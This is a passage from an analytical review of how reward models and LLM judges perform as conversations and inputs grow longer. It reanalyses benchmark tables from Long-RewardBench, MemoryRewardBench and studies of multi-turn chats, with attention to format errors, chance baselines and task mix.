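They also let reward models choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. For the middle column, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. For the last column, a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight, and a different reward model chose among them.

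| Input to the reward model | Qwen, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, single solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Solution with its own question | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without a question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The reward models kept most of their benefit when the question was removed. Selection improved the Qwen results by 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 when the question was included, and the Llama results by 7.4 points, compared with 10.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that their understanding of the problem has been overstated.

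The results with the wrong question suggest a narrower conclusion. In the Llama column, giving the reward model the wrong question removed the whole benefit. A model that ignored the question would have chosen equally well with any question, so this one must have compared the solution with the question when it had one. A perfect checker would also lose its benefit, because none of the solutions would answer the question it received.

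Removing the question probably did so little harm because a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers and makes its aim clear. Similarly, a reader can infer the student's last question from nine paragraphs on the collapse of the Roman Republic, but not the student's earlier request for five sentences. The mathematics results therefore provide little evidence about rules set early in a conversation, which a reward model usually cannot reconstruct from the reply.

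### Attention to the decisive text

Tang and colleagues looked for neglect inside the models, in an appendix to their work on long documents. They built an artificial task in which they knew which tokens of a long text were critical, either because they supported the right answer or because they were misleading. They then examined the attention heads, the components that control how much information a model takes from each earlier token. For each head, they calculated:

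attention score = (critical tokens among the head's k most attended) / (all critical tokens)

Tang and colleagues compared this with an estimate of each token's influence, which multiplies its attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The critical tokens strongly influenced the prediction but received too little attention, while irrelevant text received too much. The researchers plot this mismatch but don't quantify it.

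The paper attributes the problem to reward models' focus on qualities of the reply, such as helpfulness and safety. The attention analysis is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, since it doesn't compare models trained with and without such a focus. Attention is also an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the conversation, because the model can copy information from an early token into the hidden state of a later one and then attend only to the later one. Swapping or editing the history avoids this problem because it directly measures the effect on the score.

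### When a reply-only judgement is right

A reward model can score replies correctly while making little use of the history. Two replies to the same conversation often handle the history equally well, and people then prefer the one that is more accurate, clearer or safer. For such a pair, Δv should be close to zero, and a score based only on the reply can be correct. This can hold even when a message makes no sense without earlier turns, which Huang and colleagues found to be common, because both replies may have taken those turns into account.

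Some evidence suggests that the replies in a pair usually differ little in relevance to the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the reply. A smaller reconstruction error indicated a better match. The error was smaller for a good reply than for a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases, but it was smaller for better replies than for worse ones only about 50% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that both replies tend to be very similar in meaning to the prompt, so this similarity does little to predict which one people prefer.

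These measures are too coarse to show how often earlier instructions matter. Replies A and B are both about the Roman Republic, so a measure of topic would score them about equally, even though only one follows the student's rule.

A closer match with the prompt can also be the wrong goal. Lu and colleagues used their measure to adjust reward model training, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But they had to turn the adjustment off for some pairs, because a refusal to answer a harmful request can look less relevant than a harmful answer. Similarly, forcing Δu towards zero on every pair would discard sound preferences, such as preferring a reply with correct dates to one with wrong dates. Mao and colleagues' method reduces this risk by postponing pairs with a large Δu instead of deleting them.

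The defence of reply-only scoring also assumes that a reward model judges replies as people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this by isolating features of replies that might bias a model, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A reward model can therefore misjudge replies even when the history doesn't affect which one is better.

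## Accuracy as the input grows to 128,000 tokens

At 156 tokens per exchange, the student's conversation would need roughly 820 exchanges to reach 128,000 tokens, the largest input that many models from 2024 and 2025 accept. A single message containing a long document can reach that length, and most studies of long inputs use documents. The most detailed long-input benchmark for reward models is Long-RewardBench, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2025. It contains documents and reasoning problems, not dialogues between a user and an assistant.

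### Building the items

Each item has a question, a long context, several candidate replies and a reference judgment. The researchers took questions, contexts and correct answers from existing test sets, including LongBench, L-Eval and InfiniteBench, and generated the replies with a range of language models. They then scored every reply with an automatic measure suited to the task and used the scores to determine which reply was better. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which is based on the words that appear in the same order in both the reply and a reference summary.

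The benchmark has 1,000 preference pairs in seven areas: 240 on questions about long texts, 200 on summaries, 160 on learning a task from examples in the prompt, 140 on safety, 100 on citations, 100 on code and 60 on mathematics. Another 900 items require ranking two, three or four replies, with 300 items for each number of replies.

In half the pairs, each reply came from a different model. In the other half, one model wrote both replies, and the researchers weakened one by changing what the model could read, for example by cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context or adding 4,000 to 8,000 distracting ones. The better reply's automatic score is typically 40% to 80% higher than the worse one's, so many pairs should be easy for a judge that finds the relevant passage.

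The question usually helps with that search. For example, a question about a contract's termination clause indicates which part of the contract is relevant. The student's last question doesn't indicate that the five-sentence rule is relevant, so a judge could do well on long documents and still miss the rule in a much shorter conversation.

### The preliminary test of four judges

Tang and colleagues first tested four generative judges. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B are general language models, while Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B are fine-tuned for judging. The test pairs covered both questions about a single document and artificial reasoning problems. For each kind, the researchers sampled 150 pairs in each of seven length intervals up to 128,000 tokens.

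Below 1,000 tokens, most of the judges did well, and Skywork-Critic reached nearly 100% on the document questions. At about 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below 50%. Accuracy then fluctuated without recovering, and at 128,000 tokens only Skywork-Critic was above 50%, and only slightly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at that length. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since Qwen3-8B did about as well as the models with 70 billion parameters.

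With 150 pairs, a judge that guesses would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. Scores a little under 50% are therefore consistent with guessing, but a score of 0% needs another explanation.

### Results by length

The main experiment covers all seven areas and more models. The table gives pairwise accuracy for eight of the twelve generative judges the researchers tested without further training. The first column of numbers is the average on RewardBench, whose prompts are short.

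| Judge | RewardBench | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 82.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.0 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
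| Hermes-3-70B | 78.5 | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.9 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight judges score at least 78% on RewardBench, but at 128K tokens they range from 0% to 81%. Accuracy on short prompts is therefore a weak guide to accuracy on long ones. Skywork-Critic has the highest RewardBench score in the table but falls below 50% at 128K, while Qwen2.5-72B scores lower on RewardBench and reaches 80.8% at 128K.

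Nine of the twelve judges in the table score above 50% at 4K, including Llama-3.3-70B at 74.9%. These results don't support the paper's general claim that strong reward models drop to near-random accuracy once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50% at 4K in the preliminary test, but different tasks may explain much of the gap. The two kinds of problem in that test make up only 52 of the benchmark's 445 items at 4K, and summaries and safety items are far more common. The sudden fall at 4,000 tokens may therefore be specific to those two kinds of problem.

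### Scores far below 50%

Con-J-Qwen2-7B's score of 0.8% at 128K is too low to be explained by guessing. The published percentages are consistent with 115 pairs at that length, which would mean the model got one pair right. A judge could score this low if it identified the better reply almost every time but chose the other one, or if it always chose the first reply and the better reply nearly always came second.

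Unusable output is a much likelier cause, since a missing verdict counts as an error here too. If f is the share of unusable outputs and a is the accuracy among the rest, then:

accuracy = (1 − f) · a

If the usable verdicts are at least as accurate as guessing (a ≥ 0.5), the unusable fraction f must be at least 1 − 2 × overall accuracy. At 128K, this gives minimums of 98% unusable outputs for Con-J, 81% for Hermes-3 and 27% for Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama-3.3-70B's usable verdicts were still as accurate as they were at 4K, about half its outputs would have been unusable.

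Tang and colleagues also attribute the scores below the guessing rate to badly formatted responses, though they don't report how many outputs failed. They describe some outputs in which the judge breaks the required format or gives a verdict that ignores the context, and others in which the verdict contradicts the judge's own explanation, for instance by naming reply B when the explanation favours A. A program that reads only the verdict counts such a contradiction as an error even if the reasoning was sound. After the researchers trained Con-J, including on the output format, it scored 73.9% at 128K, so its original score of 0.8% is weak evidence of which replies it would have preferred.

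Some judges also received more text than they could process. Gemma 2 accepts about 8,000 tokens, which is consistent with its accuracy falling to 13.6% at 8K and to zero from 16K. Con-J accepts 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy was already down to 27.4% at 16K, so its input limit explains only the later results. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect in judges of code, which were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted their context window than when it had to be cut. The loss was often substantial for models with short windows.

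Input limits don't explain the results of Llama-3.3-70B and Hermes-3, which both belong to a family of models with windows of 128,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that three large Llama models lost more than 25 points on questions about documents as the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy as a judge had already fallen from 74.9% to 32.8% by 32,000 tokens, so it seems to fail at judging long texts sooner than at answering questions about them.

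### Why some scores rise with length

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rises 23 points between 4K and 128K tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B's rises 19. All the judges that Tang and colleagues trained also had their highest scores at 128K. A longer document seems unlikely to make the same comparison easier, so the pairs at 128K are probably easier for other reasons.

The mix of tasks changes a great deal as the input grows. Of the benchmark's 140 safety items, all of them pairs, 107 are in the 4K interval. They make up more than a third of the 295 pairs that the published percentages imply at that length. At 128K there are no safety or citation items, and questions about single documents have risen from 4% of all items to 45%.

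Gemini's accuracy on safety pairs is only 37.9%. If this rate holds at 4K, its accuracy on the other pairs there is about 69%, and its gain from 4K to 128K shrinks from 23 points to 12. Qwen2.5-72B scores 73.8% on safety pairs, so the same correction lowers its 4K accuracy to about 54% and increases its gain to 27 points. Safety pairs therefore explain part of Gemini's gain but none of Qwen's.

The way the researchers made the pairs also changes with length. In 500 pairs, one model wrote both replies, and the researchers spread these pairs over lengths from 16K to 128K. If those lengths refer to the last four columns of the table, which contain about 514 pairs, then nearly all the pairs in those columns are of this kind, and nearly all the pairs at 4K and 8K compare replies from two different models. A change in accuracy between 8K and 16K could then come from the length or from the kind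 of pair.

Repeated items may also affect the scores. Tang and colleagues balanced tasks and lengths by upsampling, which usually means repeating items from small groups. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) later sampled up to 60 pairs per interval from the same benchmark and removed duplicates, which left 59 pairs at 4K but only 17 at 64K. If the 128K interval contains as many repeats, far fewer than 115 of its 115 pairs are distinct, and a handful of easy documents could raise a judge's score by many points.

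Longer inputs can help on some tasks. *LEAPS* (2026), a study of how language models use long inputs, found that as the input grew, models first got better at learning patterns from examples, because strong models could use the extra examples, and then got worse. Recall stayed fairly steady, while tracking a changing state got steadily worse. However, tasks based on examples in the prompt make up only 7% of Long-RewardBench's items at 128K, too few to account for gains of about 20 points.

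Comparisons within a column are much more reliable than comparisons along a row, because all the judges in a column score the same pairs. At 128K, Qwen2.5-72B leads Llama-3.3-70B by 44 points, a gap that the difficulty of the interval can't explain. If the long intervals are easier, the drops in the lower half of the table understate how much length reduces those judges' accuracy.

### Scalar reward models on the same items

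Scalar reward models make no format errors. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues give results for two that they had not yet trained on long inputs: GRM-Llama3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the series that Liu and colleagues trained on inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues' published code has a separate setting for evaluating scalar models.

The table compares them with the two strongest judges from the upper half of the previous table. The column for pairs shows the average of each model's results in the seven areas, weighted by the number of pairs in each area.

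| Model | Type | Pairs | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 | Ranking 4 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | scalar | 72 | 41.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | scalar | 56 | 55.7 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 63 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative | 59 | 39.1 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.9 |

Both scalar models average higher overall than every untrained generative judge, although one of those judges, Qwen2.5-72B, has nine times as many parameters. On pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 leads Qwen2.5-72B by about nine points. Skywork-Reward-V2 does best on mathematics (83.3%), learning from examples (80.6%) and summaries (80.5%), and worst on safety (59.3%). The researchers' own training improved strong scalar models by only about two points, which they attribute partly to the models' already high accuracy.

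Part of this lead comes from how failures are scored. A scalar model that gets nothing from a long document still picks a reply, and would be right about half the time by chance. A judge that fails completely may give no verdict and score zero. GRM-Llama3-8B and the judge Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B both come from the Llama 3 family, whose original models accept about 8,000 tokens. OffsetBias scored 0% on pairs from 16K onwards and averaged 7.8% overall, against GRM's 47.6%. GRM's 56% on pairs is only slightly better than guessing, so the gap doesn't show that it made better use of the long documents.

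The ranking results need a different baseline from the paper's guessing rates of 16.7% for three replies and 4.2% for four. Those rates apply to getting the whole order right, but Tang and colleagues define the score as the share of positions that match the correct ranking:

score = (number of replies in their correct position) / N

A random order of N replies puts one of them in its correct position on average, whatever N is. The expected score is therefore 1/N, which is 33.3% for three replies and 25% for four. GRM's scores of 33.6% and 24.7% are within 0.3 points of these values. With this baseline, guessing would average 43.4% over the whole benchmark instead of the published 37.5%. Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B score above the published figure but below the corrected one, while both scalar models score above 43.4%.

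Skywork-Reward-V2's 41.0% on rankings of two replies is harder to explain. These items are also two-way choices, so chance is 50%, and with 300 items the result is about three standard errors below that. Format errors can't be the cause. Ties could be the cause if software cut off the replies and left two identical sequences, but the paper doesn't report any ties. The model's rankings may also differ from the labels, which automatic measures produced, although the two matched on 72% of the preference pairs.

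Tang and colleagues don't break the scalar results down by length, so they don't show whether Skywork-Reward-V2 becomes less accurate beyond its training length of 16,000 tokens. They also don't report a test with the documents removed. A reply from a model that had access to only part of a document may be vague or incomplete, and a reward model could give it a lower score without using the document. The 72% could therefore include many correct choices based on the replies alone.

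Long replies are a separate difficulty. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 scalar and generative models on long outputs and concluded that current models still cannot judge them well.

### Judges from 2026

Newer judges do much better on Long-RewardBench. Subramanian tested four generative judges and fourteen decision models on 243 of its pairs, which were 4K to 64K tokens long. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe's Jev is the best-known decision model, and Kev-4B is a small open one.

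The columns for each length cover only the 216 pairs short enough for Kev-4B, and the last column covers all 243. The table omits the 64K interval, which contains only nine of the 216 pairs. Unanswered pairs count as errors.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 243 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
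| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.6's accuracy does not clearly decline up to 32K tokens, with or without reasoning. The two Claude models score lower at some of the longer lengths, but each length interval has only 41 to 59 pairs. Opus 5.5 drops 15 points between 4K and 16K, which is less than two standard errors and so could be due to chance.

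Format errors have almost disappeared among these generative judges, which had to return only a verdict and a probability. Across all of Subramanian's benchmarks, fewer than 1% of their calls failed or gave invalid output. Their remaining errors on long inputs are therefore mostly real disagreements with the labels, and some of those labels may be wrong. Opus 5.5 scores 94.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers, but only 79.7% on Long-RewardBench at 4K, a length that such a model should handle easily. An automatic measure such as ROUGE-L can score a summary that shares more words with the reference above one that is more accurate.

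Decision models lose more accuracy as the input grows. Their fixed set of answers prevents format errors but doesn't help them process a long document. At 4K tokens, Jev is within about five points of GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but at 32K it is almost 20 points behind. Across all 243 pairs, the gap is 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 15.2). The two models were statistically indistinguishable on the short benchmarks in the same study.

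Missing answers also lower the decision models' scores, so an overall score alone doesn't show whether a model judged badly or had a short input limit. The model d1-ultra accepts only 32,000 tokens, and its service rejected 92 of the 243 pairs. Its accuracy was 45.9% when those counted as errors and 73.8% on the pairs it answered. Clef-flash scored 30.9% overall and only 43.9% on the pairs it answered, so it was close to guessing even when the input fitted.

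Some of the decline with length comes from difficulty reading the text, since a judge that can't find the answer in a document will also struggle to recognise which of two replies gives it. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev and two generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions about long texts, without any replies to judge. On LongBench, one of the sources of Long-RewardBench, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. All three models lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens.

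Subramanian's sample stops at 64K, so it doesn't test the new judges at the length where the older ones differed most. Other recent work suggests that long contexts remain difficult when the errors are subtle. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 annotated examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing, and found that leading judges struggled to identify subtle reasoning errors. These examples require the judge to check the reasoning, whereas in many Long-RewardBench pairs one reply is much worse than the other.

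The effect of length also varies between datasets. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in six datasets by reply length and measured the accuracy of four judges, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.6. In three of the datasets, accuracy generally fell as replies grew longer, but in some of the others it was higher for longer replies.

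## Accuracy as conversations gain more turns

A conversation with many turns is usually much shorter than the documents in Long-RewardBench, but the relevant text can be in any message. In one study of ordinary chats, scalar reward models were about as accurate after seven or more user messages as after four to six. But in a benchmark that tests what an assistant should remember from very long dialogues, six of thirteen generative judges scored below 50%.

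### Ordinary chats with four or more user messages

Ramnath and colleagues ran their test on preference pairs from three public collections: the "helpful" part of Anthropic's preference data, WildFeedback and Nectar. They first used conversations with at least four user messages, then repeated the test on those with at least seven. The four-message minimum left 8,210 pairs from the training split of the Anthropic data, 4,684 from WildFeedback and 6,531 from Nectar. The seven-message minimum left 548, 1,867 and 335, respectively.

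The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three models are scalar, with 70, 27 and 8 billion parameters, and each scored every pair once. GPT-4o was counted as correct only if it chose the better reply in both orders, which lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing to 25%.

| Model | Anthropic, ≥4 | Anthropic, ≥7 | WildFeedback, ≥4 | WildFeedback, ≥7 | Nectar, ≥4 | Nectar, ≥7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
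| INF-ORM | 67.4 | 66.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| QRM | 64.8 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward | 65.8 | 65.7 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 57.6 | 53.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 57.8 | 55.3 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 60.2 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o, three-stage jury | 66.2 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 86.0 |

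None of the scalar models' scores changes by more than 1.5 points between the two thresholds. However, the first group includes the second, which makes any difference look smaller. The accuracy on conversations with four to six user messages follows from the sizes of the groups (N) and their accuracies (a):

a(4 to 6) = (N(≥4) · a(≥4) − N(≥7) · a(≥7)) / (N(≥4) − N(≥7))

For INF-ORM, this gives 67.5% on the Anthropic data, compared with 66.1% for the longer conversations. The corresponding figures are 84.0% and 84.3% on WildFeedback, and 77.7% and 77.6% on Nectar. The largest change is the fall of 1.4 points on the Anthropic data, which has a standard error of about 2. The precision-weighted average of the three changes is almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval of about two points either way, so a general decline of more than two points is unlikely over this range.

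GPT-4o's accuracy varies more. When it gave only a verdict, it was 4.6 points less accurate on the longer Anthropic conversations than on those with four to six user messages, but 4.1 points more accurate on the longer Nectar ones. If extra turns alone made judging harder, accuracy should fall in both collections. The longer conversations probably differ from the shorter ones in other ways, such as their topics or the gap in quality between the two replies.

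Ramnath and colleagues ran out of GPU memory on some long inputs and counted these failures as errors. Such failures would mainly lower accuracy on long conversations, so they can't explain why the scalar models' scores stayed level, but they could exaggerate the small drop in accuracy on the Anthropic data.

Noisy labels have the opposite effect. Ramnath and colleagues found a notable number of pairs whose replies were equivalent or equally plausible, although the label always names a winner. If a share q of the labels are in effect coin flips and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, then:

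measured accuracy = (1 − q) · a + q / 2

With q = 0.3, a ten-point fall in a would lower the measured accuracy by only seven points. Noise at this level could make a real decline look smaller but would not hide a large one.

The conversations are also fairly short. The researchers kept only WildFeedback conversations in which every message has fewer than 300 words, so one with seven user messages and seven answers has fewer than 4,200 words. They put all conversations with seven or more user messages in one group. The student's twenty-message conversation would be in the same group as one with seven, and a decline that began at fifteen messages might barely affect the group's average.

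### Dialogue acts, maxims and tied verdicts

Ramnath and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o's judgments with two ideas from linguistics. In their first method, GPT-4o labels the dialogue acts in every message before it chooses a reply. A dialogue act is what a message does, such as asking a question, thanking someone or giving feedback. In the second method, GPT-4o compares the replies on twelve principles. These are derived from Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern truth, informativeness, relevance and clarity, with additions for AI assistants such as being open about one's limits.

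Users' dialogue acts differed from one message to the next about 73% of the time, and most conversations contained at least three different combinations of acts. This indicates that users often change what they are doing, so a judge that assumes the last message continues the previous request will often be wrong.

Labelling the acts improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the Anthropic data but lowered it by about two points on WildFeedback. The maxims alone did worse than a plain verdict on all three collections. The best results came from a jury that uses the methods in sequence. If the dialogue-act judge chooses the same reply in both orders, the jury uses that verdict. If not, it turns to the maxim judge, and if that judge's verdicts also disagree, to the judge that writes an explanation. The jury was about five to eight points more accurate on the main sets than GPT-4o with its better plain prompt.

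Much of the gain over the dialogue-act judge came from having fewer ties. When a judge's two verdicts disagree, one of them is right and one is wrong, but the scoring rule counts the pair as an error. The judge's average accuracy over the two orders is therefore:

average accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ · share tied

On the Anthropic training split, the dialogue-act judge was right in both orders for 60.3% of pairs and tied on 15.1%, so its average accuracy was 67.9%. The jury was right in both orders for 66.2% and tied on 4.7%, so its average accuracy was 68.6%. The jury's published score is six points higher than the judge's, but its average accuracy is less than one point higher. On the separate test split of 460 pairs, the jury's average accuracy is lower than the judge's, at 66.6% compared with 67.8%.

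The same correction removes most of the apparent gap between GPT-4o and the scalar models. On the Anthropic data, the dialogue-act judge scores 67.9% and INF-ORM scores 67.4%. On Nectar, the judge averages 82.2%, compared with 77.7% for INF-ORM, and on WildFeedback it is about three points behind INF-ORM.

INF-ORM can also replace the last judge in the jury. On longer conversations, this jury scored 67.0% on Anthropic, 85.0% on WildFeedback and 86.9% on Nectar, the best result in each case. On the Anthropic test split, however, it scored 67.0%, lower than INF-ORM alone at 68.7%.

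### How often an ordinary pair needs an early turn

If accuracy stays level as conversations gain turns, reward models could be using early turns well, or few of the pairs could require them. Ramnath and colleagues didn't remove or edit the histories, so their results can't show which explanation is right. However, Huang and colleagues found that many messages in real chats need little history, which fits the second explanation.

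Huang and colleagues also read 50 conversations closely and found three common structures. Some users start with a main text, such as a reading passage, and then ask questions about it. Others ask a series of loosely related questions. A third group works on one thing, such as fixing faulty code, and gives feedback along the way. Early turns matter most in the first structure, little in the second, and to varying degrees in the third, where the latest version of the code may contain most of the information needed for the next answer.

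History-dependent pairs are probably rarer than messages that depend on an early turn, because both replies to such a message may use the early turn correctly. If history-dependent pairs made up 5% of all pairs and accuracy on them fell from 80% to 50% as conversations grew longer, overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, which is too small a drop to detect reliably in Ramnath and colleagues' data.

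### Memory records from very long dialogues

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from the team that made Long-RewardBench, tests whether judges can recognise good memory management, using pairs in which one side has missed something. Memory management matters for assistants that keep running notes on a conversation because rereading all of it would be slow or impossible. The benchmark has 2,400 items from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long, divided equally between long-context reasoning, dialogue and long-form generation.

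The dialogue items come from conversations that can run to hundreds of turns. Two existing memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem, process each conversation turn by turn and update a record of it, then use the record to answer a question such as what a speaker's favourite game is. The better record comes from a run that processed every turn and led to the right answer. For the worse record, the researchers made the system skip updates for more than one turn. The judge receives the original dialogue, both records and both answers, and chooses the better record.

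If the student's conversation were an item, a system that skipped the first message would have no note of the five-sentence rule. The judge would need to learn the rule from the dialogue and notice that it was missing from one set of notes.

Tang and colleagues tested 13 generative judges and no scalar reward models. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for eight of the judges, again counting unusable outputs as errors.

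| Judge | Long-context reasoning | Dialogue | Long-form generation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 67.1 | 79.0 | 71.6 |
| GLM-4.5 (106B) | 69.1 | 56.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 41.6 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.8 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 51.8 |
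| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5 | 31.6 | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Average of all 13 | 60.8 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 59.5 |

Dialogue was the hardest task for every judge. Newer models did better than older ones of similar size, and Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher overall than Qwen2.5-72B, which has 18 times as many parameters. Unusable outputs are probably part of the reason Qwen2.5-7B scored only 31.6% on dialogues, as with the lowest scores on Long-RewardBench.

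The dialogue average combines four kinds of pair, two for Mem0 and two for A-Mem. In one kind for each system, the skipped updates led to a wrong answer, and a judge could choose correctly by working out the answer from the dialogue. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 64.1% of these pairs for Mem0 and 70.6% for A-Mem. In the other kind, both answers were right and only the quality of the notes differed. Claude was right on 84.3% of these pairs for A-Mem but 45.9% for Mem0, where all 13 judges scored below 50%.

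Some of the Mem0 labels are debatable. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the note labeled better records only that the speaker enjoys reading books, while the one labeled worse includes the date and more detail about what the speaker likes about reading. The researchers value concise notes, but a judge could reasonably prefer the fuller one. The low Mem0 scores may therefore partly reflect a different preference about detail rather than a failure to follow the dialogue.

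### Length and consistency

Tang and colleagues report accuracy by length for all three tasks combined. They write in their appendix that accuracy declines with length in every case, but not all of their figures show this. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rises from 70.9% at 8,000 tokens to 79.7% at 16,000, then falls to 68.8% at 128,000. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rises from 28.9% to 45.6% over the full range of lengths.

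The decline is clearer at the longest lengths. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, 11 of the 12 judges with published figures lost accuracy. Most lost between 5 and 13 points, and the two Llama models lost more than 20. Dialogues, the hardest task, rise from 32% to 40% of the items over this range, but that accounts for only one or two points of the decline. This comparison is therefore more reliable than the one across lengths in Long-RewardBench, where the mix of tasks changed much more.

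Long inputs also made verdicts less stable. The researchers swapped the two records and checked whether seven open models still chose the same one. A judge guessing at random would do so half the time. On dialogues, GLM-4.5 was consistent in 64.5% of cases, but the other six were consistent in only 22% to 40%. Rates this low suggest that the order of the records often decided the verdict, although unusable outputs may have contributed.

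Most of the models became markedly inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B as exceptions, but this is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5-72B's average of 38.5% on dialogues. Verdicts were more stable when one record led to a wrong answer. When both answers were right, the judges tended to favour the record they read first.

### Constraint density and semantic tags

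Another experiment varied how many of a task's requirements the judge could read. In this long-form generation task, the judge compared two texts, one of which broke some of the requirements, such as which dishes a menu must include in a particular week. With no requirements, the judge knew only the topic. Accuracy rose as the judge received more requirements, peaked at about a quarter of them, then levelled off or fell.

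The initial rise is expected because a judge can't detect a broken requirement that it hasn't been given. But each further requirement could expose another fault, so a judge that checked all of them should have kept improving. The result suggests that judges make poor use of long lists of requirements, though it doesn't show whether the same happens when a user adds requirements one by one over a conversation.

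Short labels seemed to help on dialogues. A-Mem attaches semantic tags to its notes, such as "gaming" or "team gameplay". Tang and colleagues compared judges on records with and without tags:

| Judge | With tags | Without tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.1 | 50.0 |

The gains of 12 to 15 points may come from very small samples. All four scores with tags match whole numbers of correct answers out of 29 (22, 20, 19 and 18). With 29 items, each score would have a standard error of eight or nine points. The four judges presumably also read the same records, so their agreement adds less support than four separate tests would.

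The tags may also help in a way that wouldn't carry over to ordinary replies. The memory system writes them from its own notes, so a record that missed part of the dialogue may have less specific tags. A judge could then pick the better record by comparing two short lists of tags, without understanding the dialogue any better.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference is how the researchers obtained their pairs. Ramnath and colleagues sampled existing pairs, many of which probably differ in ways that are clear from the last exchange. Tang and colleagues created the difference by skipping part of the dialogue, so the missing information matters in every pair. A reward model could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

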